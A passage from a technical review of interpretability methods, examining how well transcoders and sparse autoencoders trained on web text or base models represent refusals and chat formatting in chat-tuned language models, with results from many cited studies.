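Ameisen and colleagues' CLT had features for refusal, and they were active on the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply. But the path from them back to the request ended in error nodes on the scrambled words. The graph could not show whether the model had decoded the scrambled words, recognised a few fragments such as the one for passwords, or treated the scrambling itself as suspicious. These reasons for refusing would probably generalise differently to other prompts.

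Ameisen and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusual prompt, and they warn that even zero error on the training text would not rule out such failures. For example, a transcoder trained to copy the absolute-value function using only positive numbers could return its input unchanged and have no error in training, but it would be wrong on every negative number. They hope that training on broad data and requiring a CLT to match the output of every layer, not just the model's final output, will limit the problem in practice. Neither guarantees this, so they check the mechanisms afterwards by changing features and observing the effects.

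Scrambled text may also be inherently hard to describe with a few features. The model may combine many weak guesses about what each fragment means, in which case even a CLT trained on scrambled text would have large errors. Unusual spelling does affect the models themselves. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), putting a typo into 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 67% to 51%.

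### Editing one fact

A more controlled experiment keeps the prompt the same and changes the model. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They used MEMIT, which makes small changes to the MLP weights in a few layers. They then traced the edited model with a CLT trained on the original one. The CLT had therefore not been trained on the computation that produced the new answer, although the prompt text was ordinary.

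Over 20 edits, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. The drop was similar when the prompt was rephrased. Neither score changed much on control prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other things in Paris, so the damage was specific to the computation that had changed. The larger drop in replacement score also fits the arithmetic for chains, since the edits were in layers 3 to 10 of 26, fairly close to the prompt.

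Here the text was familiar and the weights were new, so this differs from the usual training-data mismatch. It still shows what can happen when a CLT is applied to a computation absent from its training. Friedman and Song also continued training the CLT on the edited model, using general wiki text, but the replacement score did not recover. The frequency argument would predict this, since general text rarely mentions any one edited fact. However, the extra training used only about 181,000 tokens, so training on more of the same text might still work.

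The graphs of the edited models were still partly readable. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the graph included features for Rome, Italy and Roman history. But some features appeared after many unrelated edits, and the text that activated them had no recognisable pattern. One appeared in 12 of 25 edits, at the position where MEMIT makes its change. Friedman and Song suspect that it responds to the edit itself rather than to any fact, and advise readers to discount it. Such a feature would count as explained input in both scores.

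### Extra features and wrong labels

Suresh and colleagues provide some evidence, from SAEs, that unfamiliar text activates additional features. They trained a small character-level GPT-2 model on clean children's stories, and trained an SAE for each layer on the same stories. They then added typos, which were absent from the training stories. When every word had a typo, the layer 6 SAE used nearly 30% more distinct features per story than on the clean version. The number of features rose almost linearly with the share of words that had typos.

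They call most of the extra features spurious, because the features' concepts do not appear in the original stories. A graph built from them would probably be more cluttered and harder to interpret, even if its error nodes were small. But the experiment doesn't show whether the extra features come from the model or the SAE. Typos were new to both, so the model may have represented irrelevant concepts, and the SAE may have described them correctly.

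This increase is possible because their SAEs don't limit the number of active features. On unfamiliar text, a dictionary that activates a fixed number of features per token, like the best of Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs, can only activate different features or leave more error.

Wrong labels are harder to detect, because they need not increase the error. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features that indicate a question is answerable do so across different kinds of question. The study used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2. The researchers chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions paired with passages. In half of the examples, the passage did not answer the question. At layer 31, the best single features distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions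 with about 80% accuracy. A researcher who saw one of these features in a graph could reasonably label it "answerable question" or "unanswerable question", depending on which it indicated.

Heindrich and colleagues then tested the same features on four other datasets. The first had SQuAD-style questions, and the second had yes/no questions about a passage. In the third, the model had to complete an equation, and in the unanswerable version one of the variables had no value. The fourth asked for the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name. Several of the SQuAD features worked well on equations, and a few worked on the SQuAD-style questions and the actors, but they did badly on the yes/no questions. The researchers describe the transfer as ranging from almost random to better than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

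The SAEs did contain useful features for all these datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues chose features separately for each dataset, the best single feature was always over 80% accurate, but it generally differed between datasets. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Rewording the instructions in the SQuAD prompts made little difference, so the difficulty came from the kind of question, not its exact phrasing.

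In a trace, the feature labelled "unanswerable question" might be inactive on an equation with an undefined variable, which would wrongly suggest that the model had not detected the problem. Or the feature might be active for some other reason, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the model had detected it. The error nodes could be small in both cases.

The study is weaker evidence about training-data mismatch than about labels. Heindrich and colleagues never varied the SAEs' training text. Linear probes, which do not use a dictionary, also transferred unevenly, so the model may have no single concept of answerability. With 131,000 features to choose from, the best one for a narrow dataset may also track something simpler. For example, a feature for famous people would do well on the actors without representing answerability.

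Ameisen and colleagues found wrong labels among CLT features too. They first interpreted one feature as meaning that a sum ends in 5, based on examples in ordinary text. When they plotted its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A sum like 17 + 18 also ends in 5 but would not activate it. They could correct this label because they could test every input of interest. They expect the problem to be much worse for the many gradations of refusal features, for which no complete list of inputs exists.

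Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling whether some features respond only to certain inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in the examples. How specific a feature seems depends on the text used for labelling, which can differ from the text used for training. They took their examples from public datasets, including two collections of chat conversations. Someone tracing specialised prompts can therefore improve the labels by looking for examples in similar prompts, without retraining the transcoder. This would correct a misleading label but would not add a missing feature.

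### Published scores are a poor baseline

A replacement score of 0.3 on a refusal does not show a mismatch just because published scores are higher. The CLT scores quoted earlier from Ameisen and colleagues, 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, are for a CLT with 10 million features on a sentence about contacting patent examiners by telephone. Their wider graph evaluation used 260 short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. All of this is pretraining-style text, so none of these results measure how the CLT would do on chat.

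Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement on 100 prompts. They drew the prompts from the same mixture as the training data, one-eighth of which was instruction-following text. They kept only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly and that token was fairly rare and had not already appeared in the prompt. A refusal often begins with a stock phrase, so it could score differently for reasons unrelated to missing features.

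### Testing one prompt

A better baseline comes from running the same dictionary on text that resembles its training data but was not part of it. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, a researcher can compute the relative error

$$r_t^\ell = \frac{\lVert y_t^\ell - \hat{y}_t^\ell \rVert^2}{\lVert y_t^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{y}^\ell$ is the layer's average output, and see where the prompt's errors fall in the range for familiar text. The comparison has to be within layers, because ordinary error varies so much between them. In the CLT by Zhuo and colleagues that left over 40% unexplained in some middle layers, the share was only 5% to 12% in the first few layers and under 4% in the last. An error of 30% would be alarming in layer 2 and unremarkable in layer 17. It also makes sense to leave out the first token, since many dictionaries have no training on it.

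Suresh and colleagues combine error with the rarity of the active features in a single score for SAEs:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training set and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. The second term therefore increases when normally rare features are strongly active, which can reveal some cases where the error is small. On a small GPT-2 model, typos in half the words raised the average score from 528 to 569, a modest difference for such damaged text. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text. The score is probably more useful for comparing sets of prompts than for judging a single prompt.

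Another check is to run the replacement model on the prompts of interest and count how often its next token matches the original model's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applies this check to 50 prompts from each stage of its task, using four sizes of model, and reports that 98.7% of tokens match for the smallest. The check is informative only if the error terms are left out, because adding them back makes the match exact. It also cannot show whether the features have the right labels.

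If the error is unusually high, the next step is to find where it affects the output. A large error may have little effect, so it helps to add up the influence of the error nodes separately for each token and layer. In the malware example, the errors were concentrated on the scrambled words, which suggests that the missing features involve the request rather than the refusal. The signs of the edges are also worth checking. If a feature and an error node at the same token have large, opposite effects on the same target, the error may be cancelling out a feature that should not have been active.

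Matched prompts can then narrow down the cause. The malware request could be compared with the same request in normal spelling and with a harmless request scrambled in the same way. If the error is high on both scrambled prompts and low on the plain one, the spelling is the cause. If it is high on both malware requests but low on the harmless one, the subject is more likely the cause. Ameisen and colleagues use pairs of prompts for a related purpose, comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find features active for only one of the two. Friedman and Song's control prompts serve the same purpose for edited facts.

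High error on one kind of prompt could come from missing training data or from the model's computation being harder to describe there. The most direct way to tell is to trace the same prompt with two transcoders that differ only in their training text. If the error is lower with the transcoder trained on text more like the prompt, missing training data was at least part of the cause. This test requires matched pairs of transcoders, such as those in Gemma Scope 2 for base and chat models.

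If no second transcoder exists, the graph can be built from the model's own neurons instead. Neurons have no separate training text, so this mismatch cannot affect them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses neurons to trace signs of distress in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, with a language model selecting those related to apology and distress from a much larger set. A neuron graph could show which earlier tokens and layers contributed to something that a transcoder left as error, although most of the neurons would be hard to interpret.

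Ablation tests whether the features in a graph have the effects the graph shows. The researcher sets a feature's activation to zero, runs the rest of the model and measures the change. If removing a refusal feature that the graph shows as influential barely affects the refusal, the graph is wrong in some way. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first. This is reasonably good on average, but the graph could still be badly wrong on a particular prompt.

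A successful ablation can be weaker evidence for the graph than it seems. With attention frozen, the same fixed weights determine both the edge and the direct effect of one feature on the next, so the effect is almost certain to match the graph. The more informative test is whether the effect continues as predicted through later features. An unsuccessful ablation is also ambiguous, because a weak effect may just mean that the concept is spread over several features. Friedman and Song found that single features rarely changed the answer much, while groups of them did.

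Error nodes can also make ablation inaccurate. Changing one feature would change the later errors in the real model, but interventions often keep those errors at their old values. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests this with SAEs by setting the later features to exactly the values they should have after an intervention. The result is still inaccurate because the old error remains. This probably matters more when the error is large, so ablation may be least reliable on the prompts that the dictionary fits worst.

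## Do dictionaries trained on web text miss refusals and chat formatting?

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compares how well SAEs represent refusals when only their training text differs. Although it doesn't test transcoders, the study is the best controlled evidence on how web-trained dictionaries handle chat prompts, and later work builds on it.

### Two SAEs on one chat model

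Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an Alibaba chat model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters. One SAE was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical.

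Both SAEs were trained on text in Qwen's chat template. Each Pile document was formatted as a user message, followed by the tokens that open the assistant's turn but no reply. Each LMSYS example contained a real user message and a reply. Because both training sets included template tokens, the presence of those tokens alone cannot explain a difference between the SAEs. Their frequency and position could still explain some of it. Pile documents tend to be much longer than chat messages, so template tokens were probably rarer in the Pile training text, and they never came after a request. A transcoder trained on plain web pages has had no training on the template at all, so the Pile SAE is a generous stand-in for one.

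| Training text | Test text | Explained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 75 |
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 71 |

On chat text, the Pile SAE explains 75.4% of the variance and leaves 24.6% unexplained, while the chat SAE leaves 18.8% unexplained. Better-matched training data therefore removes 5.8 percentage points, or about a quarter, of the Pile SAE's error. If transcoders behave similarly, most of the error on an ordinary chat prompt is not caused by mismatch.

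The two SAEs have the same sparsity penalty, but on chat text the Pile SAE activates about a third more features per token than the chat SAE and still reconstructs activations less accurately. Comparing them at equal sparsity would probably widen the reconstruction gap.

The last two rows show that the chat SAE leaves 25.9% unexplained on Pile text, compared with 19.2% for the Pile SAE. Each SAE outperforms the other on its own kind of text by a similar margin, which helps rule out the explanation that chat text is simply harder to reconstruct.

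Kissane and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the increase in next-token prediction loss. On chat text, the loss rose by 0.50 with the Pile SAE and 0.39 with the chat SAE. These figures are averages over 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the gap between the two SAEs could be much larger on the few tokens that determine whether a model refuses.

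### Reconstructing the refusal direction

To look at refusals specifically, Kissane and colleagues used the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had introduced earlier the same year. They took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

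They then ran the same activations through an SAE and took the difference between the averages of the reconstructions. The decoder's bias is the same for both groups and cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of decoder vectors:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i.$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on each group and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. Any reconstruction error that is the same on harmful and harmless instructions also cancels. The remaining error affects the distinction between them, so it is the part a researcher tracing a refusal would care about.

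The chat SAE's reconstruction was much closer to the true refusal direction than the Pile SAE's, and the chat SAE used fewer active features on chat text. An SAE trained only on user messages from LMSYS, with just 100 million tokens, also did better than the Pile SAE. User messages are therefore enough for this task, which makes sense because the refusal direction comes from a position before the reply starts.

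Kissane and colleagues next tested how many features each SAE needs to approximate $r$. They ranked the features by the size of their weight in the sum above, kept the top $k$, and refitted the weights to match $r$ as closely as possible. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to beat a single feature from the chat SAE.

The Pile SAE therefore captures part of the refusal direction but spreads it over many weak features, which pruning tends to remove from a graph. The exact ratio depends on how the features are chosen. Ranking them by weight does not find the set that jointly fits best, so a better selection method might require fewer than 32 Pile features.

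The most important features also differ in meaning. Kissane and colleagues interpreted the top three from each SAE by looking at the chat text that activates them most:

| SAE | Weight | What activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.55 | Template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat | 0.92 | The same, often for requests with sexual content |
| Chat | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
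| Pile | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

Both SAEs have a feature for the end of a harmless instruction. For harmful instructions, the chat SAE has two features that clearly relate to refusals, while the Pile SAE has two that do not.

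The Pile SAE's top feature also illustrates the labelling problem. Its label mentions the end of an assistant's reply, but the SAE was trained on text that contained no replies. The token that closes a turn always came at the end of a web document there, so the feature may indicate the end of any long passage. With the chat-based label, a trace would appear to show a feature for finished replies active before the reply had begun.

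Kissane and colleagues also found the feature in each SAE whose decoder vector is most similar to the refusal direction. The chat SAE's closest feature was much more similar than the Pile SAE's, and it steered the model's refusals more effectively. The Pile SAE's closest feature seems to represent references to harm in general, and it is often active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than at the end of the request. The frequency argument predicts this coarser match, because text that mentions harm is fairly common on the web and harmful instructions addressed to an assistant are rare. Kissane and colleagues give the same explanation, and suggest using either much larger SAEs or better-chosen training text.

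A stand-in of this kind would be especially misleading in a trace because "the request mentions something harmful" is a reasonable explanation for a refusal, and a reader would have little reason to suspect that a more specific feature was missing. But the two features would give different predictions for a harmless question about the history of terrorism.

### Chat text mattered more than the chat model

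To compare the effects of training text and model version, Kissane and colleagues trained another pair of SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, using the same tokens, template and settings. They tested how well each SAE reconstructs the chat model's refusal direction.

The base-model SAE trained on chat text did better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. It also had a single feature closer to the refusal direction than any in the chat-model SAE. At least for this task, the text an SAE was trained on mattered more than which model's activations it was trained on. This result doesn't settle whether base-model dictionaries transfer well in general.

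A chat-model dictionary trained on web text, like He, Wang and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen3, may represent refusals worse than a base-model dictionary trained on conversations, so training data matters when choosing among published dictionaries.

Kissane and colleagues call their study an interim report. It covers one layer of one very small model and one SAE design. They trained only one SAE per combination of model and text, so some of the differences could come from the random starting weights, which changed many of the features in the earlier GPT-2 experiments. This makes the results for single features less certain than those for explained variance. The study includes no transcoders or attribution graphs, so we can only infer the effect on a trace.

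### Evidence from larger models

Results from Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about four times as many parameters, offer some support. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers, trained on the base model, and trained them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed refusal direction and the true one rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Measured by squared length (one minus the squared cosine), the part of the refusal direction that the SAE misses fell from about 26% to about 4%.

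This comparison is less clean than Kissane and colleagues' because the finetuned SAEs had more training as well as different text, and the extra training was meant to fit them to the chat model. But the improvement is notably large given how well the original base-model SAEs score on a common measure, the percentage of loss recovered, where 0% means deleting the activations and 100% means leaving them unchanged. When Yeo and colleagues inserted these SAEs into the chat model and ran it on its own replies, the SAEs recovered 98% to 99% of the loss. Finetuning raised this to about 100%.

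The original SAEs raised the loss from 0.30 to between 0.42 and 0.48, and the finetuned ones raised it to between 0.32 and 0.34, so finetuning removed roughly three-quarters or more of the added loss at every layer. Yeo and colleagues consider the difference in loss unimportant for their purposes. But the recovery score uses deleting the activations as its baseline, which is so destructive that a dictionary can score nearly perfectly and still miss a good deal of what matters in chat.

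On harmful prompts, the measure is nearly useless for judging how faithful a reconstruction is. Inserting the base-model SAE at layer 15 lowered the chat model's loss on the prompt text from 5.65 to 5.37. Chat models are trained to answer users rather than to predict what users write, so reconstruction errors that make the model behave more like a base model might lower this loss.

How researchers arrange chat text during training may also matter. They commonly train SAEs on unrelated texts joined into long blocks, so attention can carry information from one conversation into the next. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) process each conversation separately when training SAEs for chat models. They report large improvements in reconstruction and interpretability, and find that changing SAE features on special tokens can improve the model's answers.

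### Which features are specific to chat?

A different approach is to look for concepts that the chat model represents and its base model does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each feature has one activation but two decoder vectors, one per model:

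$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web pages and LMSYS conversations. Each feature has one vector for the base model and one for the chat model, and both should have substantial length if the concept exists in both models. They call a feature chat-only if its base vector is less than a fifth as long as its chat vector.

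Their first crosscoder used a sparsity penalty like the one in ordinary SAEs and produced 3,176 chat-only features. They then tested how well each feature's chat vector helps explain the base model's activations, and 2,132 of the features (67%) turned out to be spurious. This happened because the penalty grows with the length of both vectors, so if a concept is weaker in the base model, training can shrink its base vector to zero even though the concept is still there. A second crosscoder, which limits the number of active features without penalising vector length, produced only 134 chat-only features, and one of them failed the same test.

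Those 134 features are about 0.2% of the dictionary, whereas about 85% of its features have vectors of similar length in both models. By this count, finetuning for chat adds very little that is new. The number is lower in other models, at 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. These are not reliable counts of everything a base-model dictionary lacks, because the method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations, and a crosscoder misses rare concepts for the same reason an SAE does.

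The chat-only features are mostly easy to interpret. Some respond to questions about the model's own experiences, false statements by the user, or the requested length of a reply. Several others concern specific kinds of refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and is strongly active when a user expresses dislike of French people but inactive on a question about building a bomb. When Minder and colleagues artificially activated the harmful-instructions feature on the question "How do I make cheese?", the model began by refusing to explain. A trace with only a coarse feature for harm could not show which kind of refusal had occurred.

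About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. To test how much those tokens matter, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, but kept the chat model's own activations on template tokens. Over the first few tokens of the reply, keeping those activations closed roughly half the gap between the predictions made from base activations and the real chat model's predictions. A few formatting tokens evidently account for much of what makes a chat model behave like one. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper on transcoder-like networks that capture the effects of finetuning, also reports features for template tokens.

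Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features in Gemma and Llama are most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt, and much less active if those tokens are left out. They suspect this is because finetuning uses the template. Their features came from SAEs trained on base models, so a base-model dictionary can have features that are active on template tokens, but this doesn't show how much the dictionary misses. A prompt has only a few template tokens, so even a very large error on them would hardly change the average over the whole prompt. It therefore makes sense to measure the error on those tokens separately.

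It is less clear whether a dictionary itself needs to be trained on the chat template. Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained for the same two models without the template. Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder with the same type of penalty. The missing template may explain part of the difference, but Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder was also much smaller, and many of the chat-only features in both are spurious.

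Even a dictionary trained on chat text in the right format leaves out much of what is specific to chat. Minder and colleagues split the chat model's activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it leaves as error, then substituted each in turn into the base model's activations. Over full replies, the error brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than the reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens examined, the reconstruction did more than twice as well as the error. These results are fairly encouraging for tracing refusals, which usually show in the opening words, but much less so for tracing behavior in the middle of a long answer.

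### Does chat data close the gap to a linear probe?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features can detect that a user wants to do something harmful. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with linear probes on the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had the same weakness as Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE. Their training text was pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. After disappointing early results, Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs lacked chat features. They tried both training new SAEs on chat data and finetuning the existing ones.

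The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 of a different kind. To make the task harder, jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) were added to some prompts. Others were given instructions that make a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only for its word count. The jailbreaks and instructions in the test set did not appear in the training set.

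The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the test set, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single feature from the original SAEs did much worse, and finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Combining five or more features brought the SAEs close to the linear probe, although a small gap generally remained on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

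Chat data therefore also helps in a model about 18 times the size of Kissane and colleagues'. But a lack of suitable training text doesn't seem to explain the remaining half of the gap. Training from scratch on chat data was not clearly better than finetuning. Adding the prompts used to train the probes to the finetuning data made no significant difference either, although it is hard to think of better-matched text. Smith and colleagues describe the results as noisy, so only fairly large differences would have shown up.

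They offer several possible reasons for the remaining gap. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case no single feature could capture it, however good the dictionary. The SAEs may also have failed to learn relevant concepts that the model does represent. A linear probe also has the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of the exact distinction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a parallel study covering many more datasets, also found that SAE features rarely beat simpler methods, so the difficulty isn't specific to chat.

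In a test that bears more directly on error nodes, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, so the probes could use only the information the SAEs kept. Compared with a probe on the original activations, performance on the unfamiliar jailbreaks fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with SAEs finetuned on chat data. Finetuning therefore recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance. The losses are small in absolute terms, but they mean that some information about harmful intent ended up in the error even after finetuning.

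### The missing test on transcoders

Nobody appears to have published a transcoder version of Kissane and colleagues' experiment. The closest work is Google DeepMind's release for Gemma 3. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes finetuning every transcoder on chat data for use with the chat models. The users' messages came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open collection, and Gemma 3 wrote the replies. This avoids a weakness of the original LMSYS data, whose replies come from other models.

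Unless they say otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on pretraining text, and they report no comparison of transcoders on web and chat prompts. They do compare attribution graphs from CLTs and per-layer transcoders for the 1-billion-parameter chat model, but the prompt is "The National Data Authority (N", which the model completes with an abbreviation and which contains no request it could refuse.

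Running both versions of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder on the same chat prompts would measure how much the finetuning helps. It would not show how much of any difference comes from the training text, because the base version was also trained on a different model. Separating the two effects would require a third transcoder, trained on the chat model with web text.

The gap for transcoders could be larger or smaller than for SAEs, depending on how much the MLPs contribute to a refusal. If attention carries an already computed signal that the request is harmful to the template tokens, and the MLPs there do little with it, a transcoder may have small errors on those tokens even without a refusal feature. If the MLPs there combine several signals to produce the refusal, a missing feature would be more damaging, because the trace would stop at the most important step.

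Even a modest gap could compound over several steps, as in the earlier chain example. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of influence explained at each step of a five-step chain equals the share of variance explained in Kissane and colleagues' chat test. The replacement score would be $0.754^5 \approx 0.24$ with the Pile dictionary and $0.812^5 \approx 0.35$ with the chat dictionary. Explained variance is not the same as the explained share of influence, so the real scores could be quite different.

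Researchers trace sensitive conversations with whatever transcoders are available. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and includes graphs for 20 replies from three small open models. Transcoders were available for two of the models but not for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the study traced that model's replies using Qwen3-1.7B and its transcoders. Those graphs therefore describe how Qwen3 processes text that Qwen2.5 wrote. The study presents its graphs as descriptions of which concepts recur, not as causal mechanisms. This restriction is sensible because the transcoders' error on such conversations is unknown.

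## Can a dictionary trained on a base model be used on its chat version?

When researchers trace a chat prompt with a base model's dictionary, the text differs from the dictionary's training text, and the activations come from a model whose weights have changed. In Kissane and colleagues' refusal experiment, the text mattered more than the model version, but the experiment covered only one direction in one small model. Other studies have measured transfer more broadly, nearly all with SAEs.

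### The case that SAEs transfer

The idea that base-model SAEs work on chat models goes back to Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained pairs of SAEs on the middle layers of three base models (Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B) and their chat versions. They used the Pile without chat formatting for all the SAEs, so the two SAEs in each pair differed only in which model supplied the activations.

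They then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured next-token loss on Pile text. By this measure, the base model's SAE was almost as good as the chat model's own SAE for Mistral, with a loss of 1.80 compared with 1.78. The chat model's loss with no SAE was 1.70.

Explained variance gives a less favourable picture. The table shows results on the chat models, for Pile text and for the models' own replies to about 50 instructions:

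| Chat model | Text | SAE from chat model | SAE from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Pile | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Replies | 54.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Pile | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Replies | 66.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Pile | 79.1% | Below zero |
| Gemma 1 2B | Replies | 70.8% | Below zero |

On Pile text, Qwen's base SAE leaves 41% of the variance unexplained, compared with 24% for the chat model's SAE, but it raises the loss by less (0.24 compared with 0.43). A dictionary can do well on one metric and badly on the other because explained variance measures how large the errors are, while the increase in loss measures how much they affect predictions on average. The base SAE explains less variance partly because it activates fewer features per token.

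The table also separates the effects of text and model. For Mistral, moving from Pile text to replies lowers the chat model's SAE score by 15 percentage points, while using the base model's SAE instead lowers it by 5 to 8. For Qwen, the change of text lowers the score by about 10 points and the change of SAE by 10 to 17, so text is not always the bigger problem. However, replies may be harder to reconstruct than Pile text, and none of these SAEs was trained on chat text, so we can't tell how much of the drop is avoidable.

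Transfer failed completely for Gemma. With the base SAE inserted, the chat model's loss on Pile text rose from 3.13 to 10.12. The transfer study attributes this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models. A dictionary's scores on the model it was trained on would not reveal this failure, so transfer needs to be tested separately for each pair of models.

Even in the other two models, the base SAEs failed on the about 0.2% of tokens that have extremely large activations. The table leaves these tokens out. In Mistral's chat model they are almost all start-of-sequence tokens and line breaks, and in Qwen's they all fall within the first ten positions. Including them lowered the variance explained by Mistral's base SAE to 32% and Qwen's to below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average activation.

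A little finetuning mostly fixed this. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues finetuned Mistral's base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations and reached 65% with the extreme tokens included, compared with 69% for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. The finetuning text still came from the Pile, so the SAE improved by adapting to the chat model, not by training on conversations.

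Lieberum and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, on 1,024 of the chat model's replies. Their base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model did, but the gap in explained variance was larger. They suggest that finetuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. Lacking the new features would then hurt a base SAE's explained variance more than its loss.

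### Old features in new situations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) develop the reweighting idea further in *Feature Drift*. They argue that finetuning recombines existing concepts rather than creating new ones. If so, a base SAE would already have most of the features a chat model needs, but they would activate in different situations.

One study trained SAEs on web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. It then changed the text and the model one at a time. Running conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M through the base model raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 points.

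SAEs trained on the chat models and chat text did about 9 points better than the transferred ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. They reconstructed chat activations about as well as base SAEs do on their own models and text, so chat activations are not inherently harder to reconstruct.

The Qwen models were an exception, with almost no loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues think this is because Qwen's base models saw a lot of conversation data in pretraining. That would explain why switching models made little difference. It is less clear why switching the text also made little difference, because the SAEs were trained on web text.

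To test for drift directly, they ran the same web text through the base and chat models and kept the tokens where the two activations differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9). These were 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For each one they calculated

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

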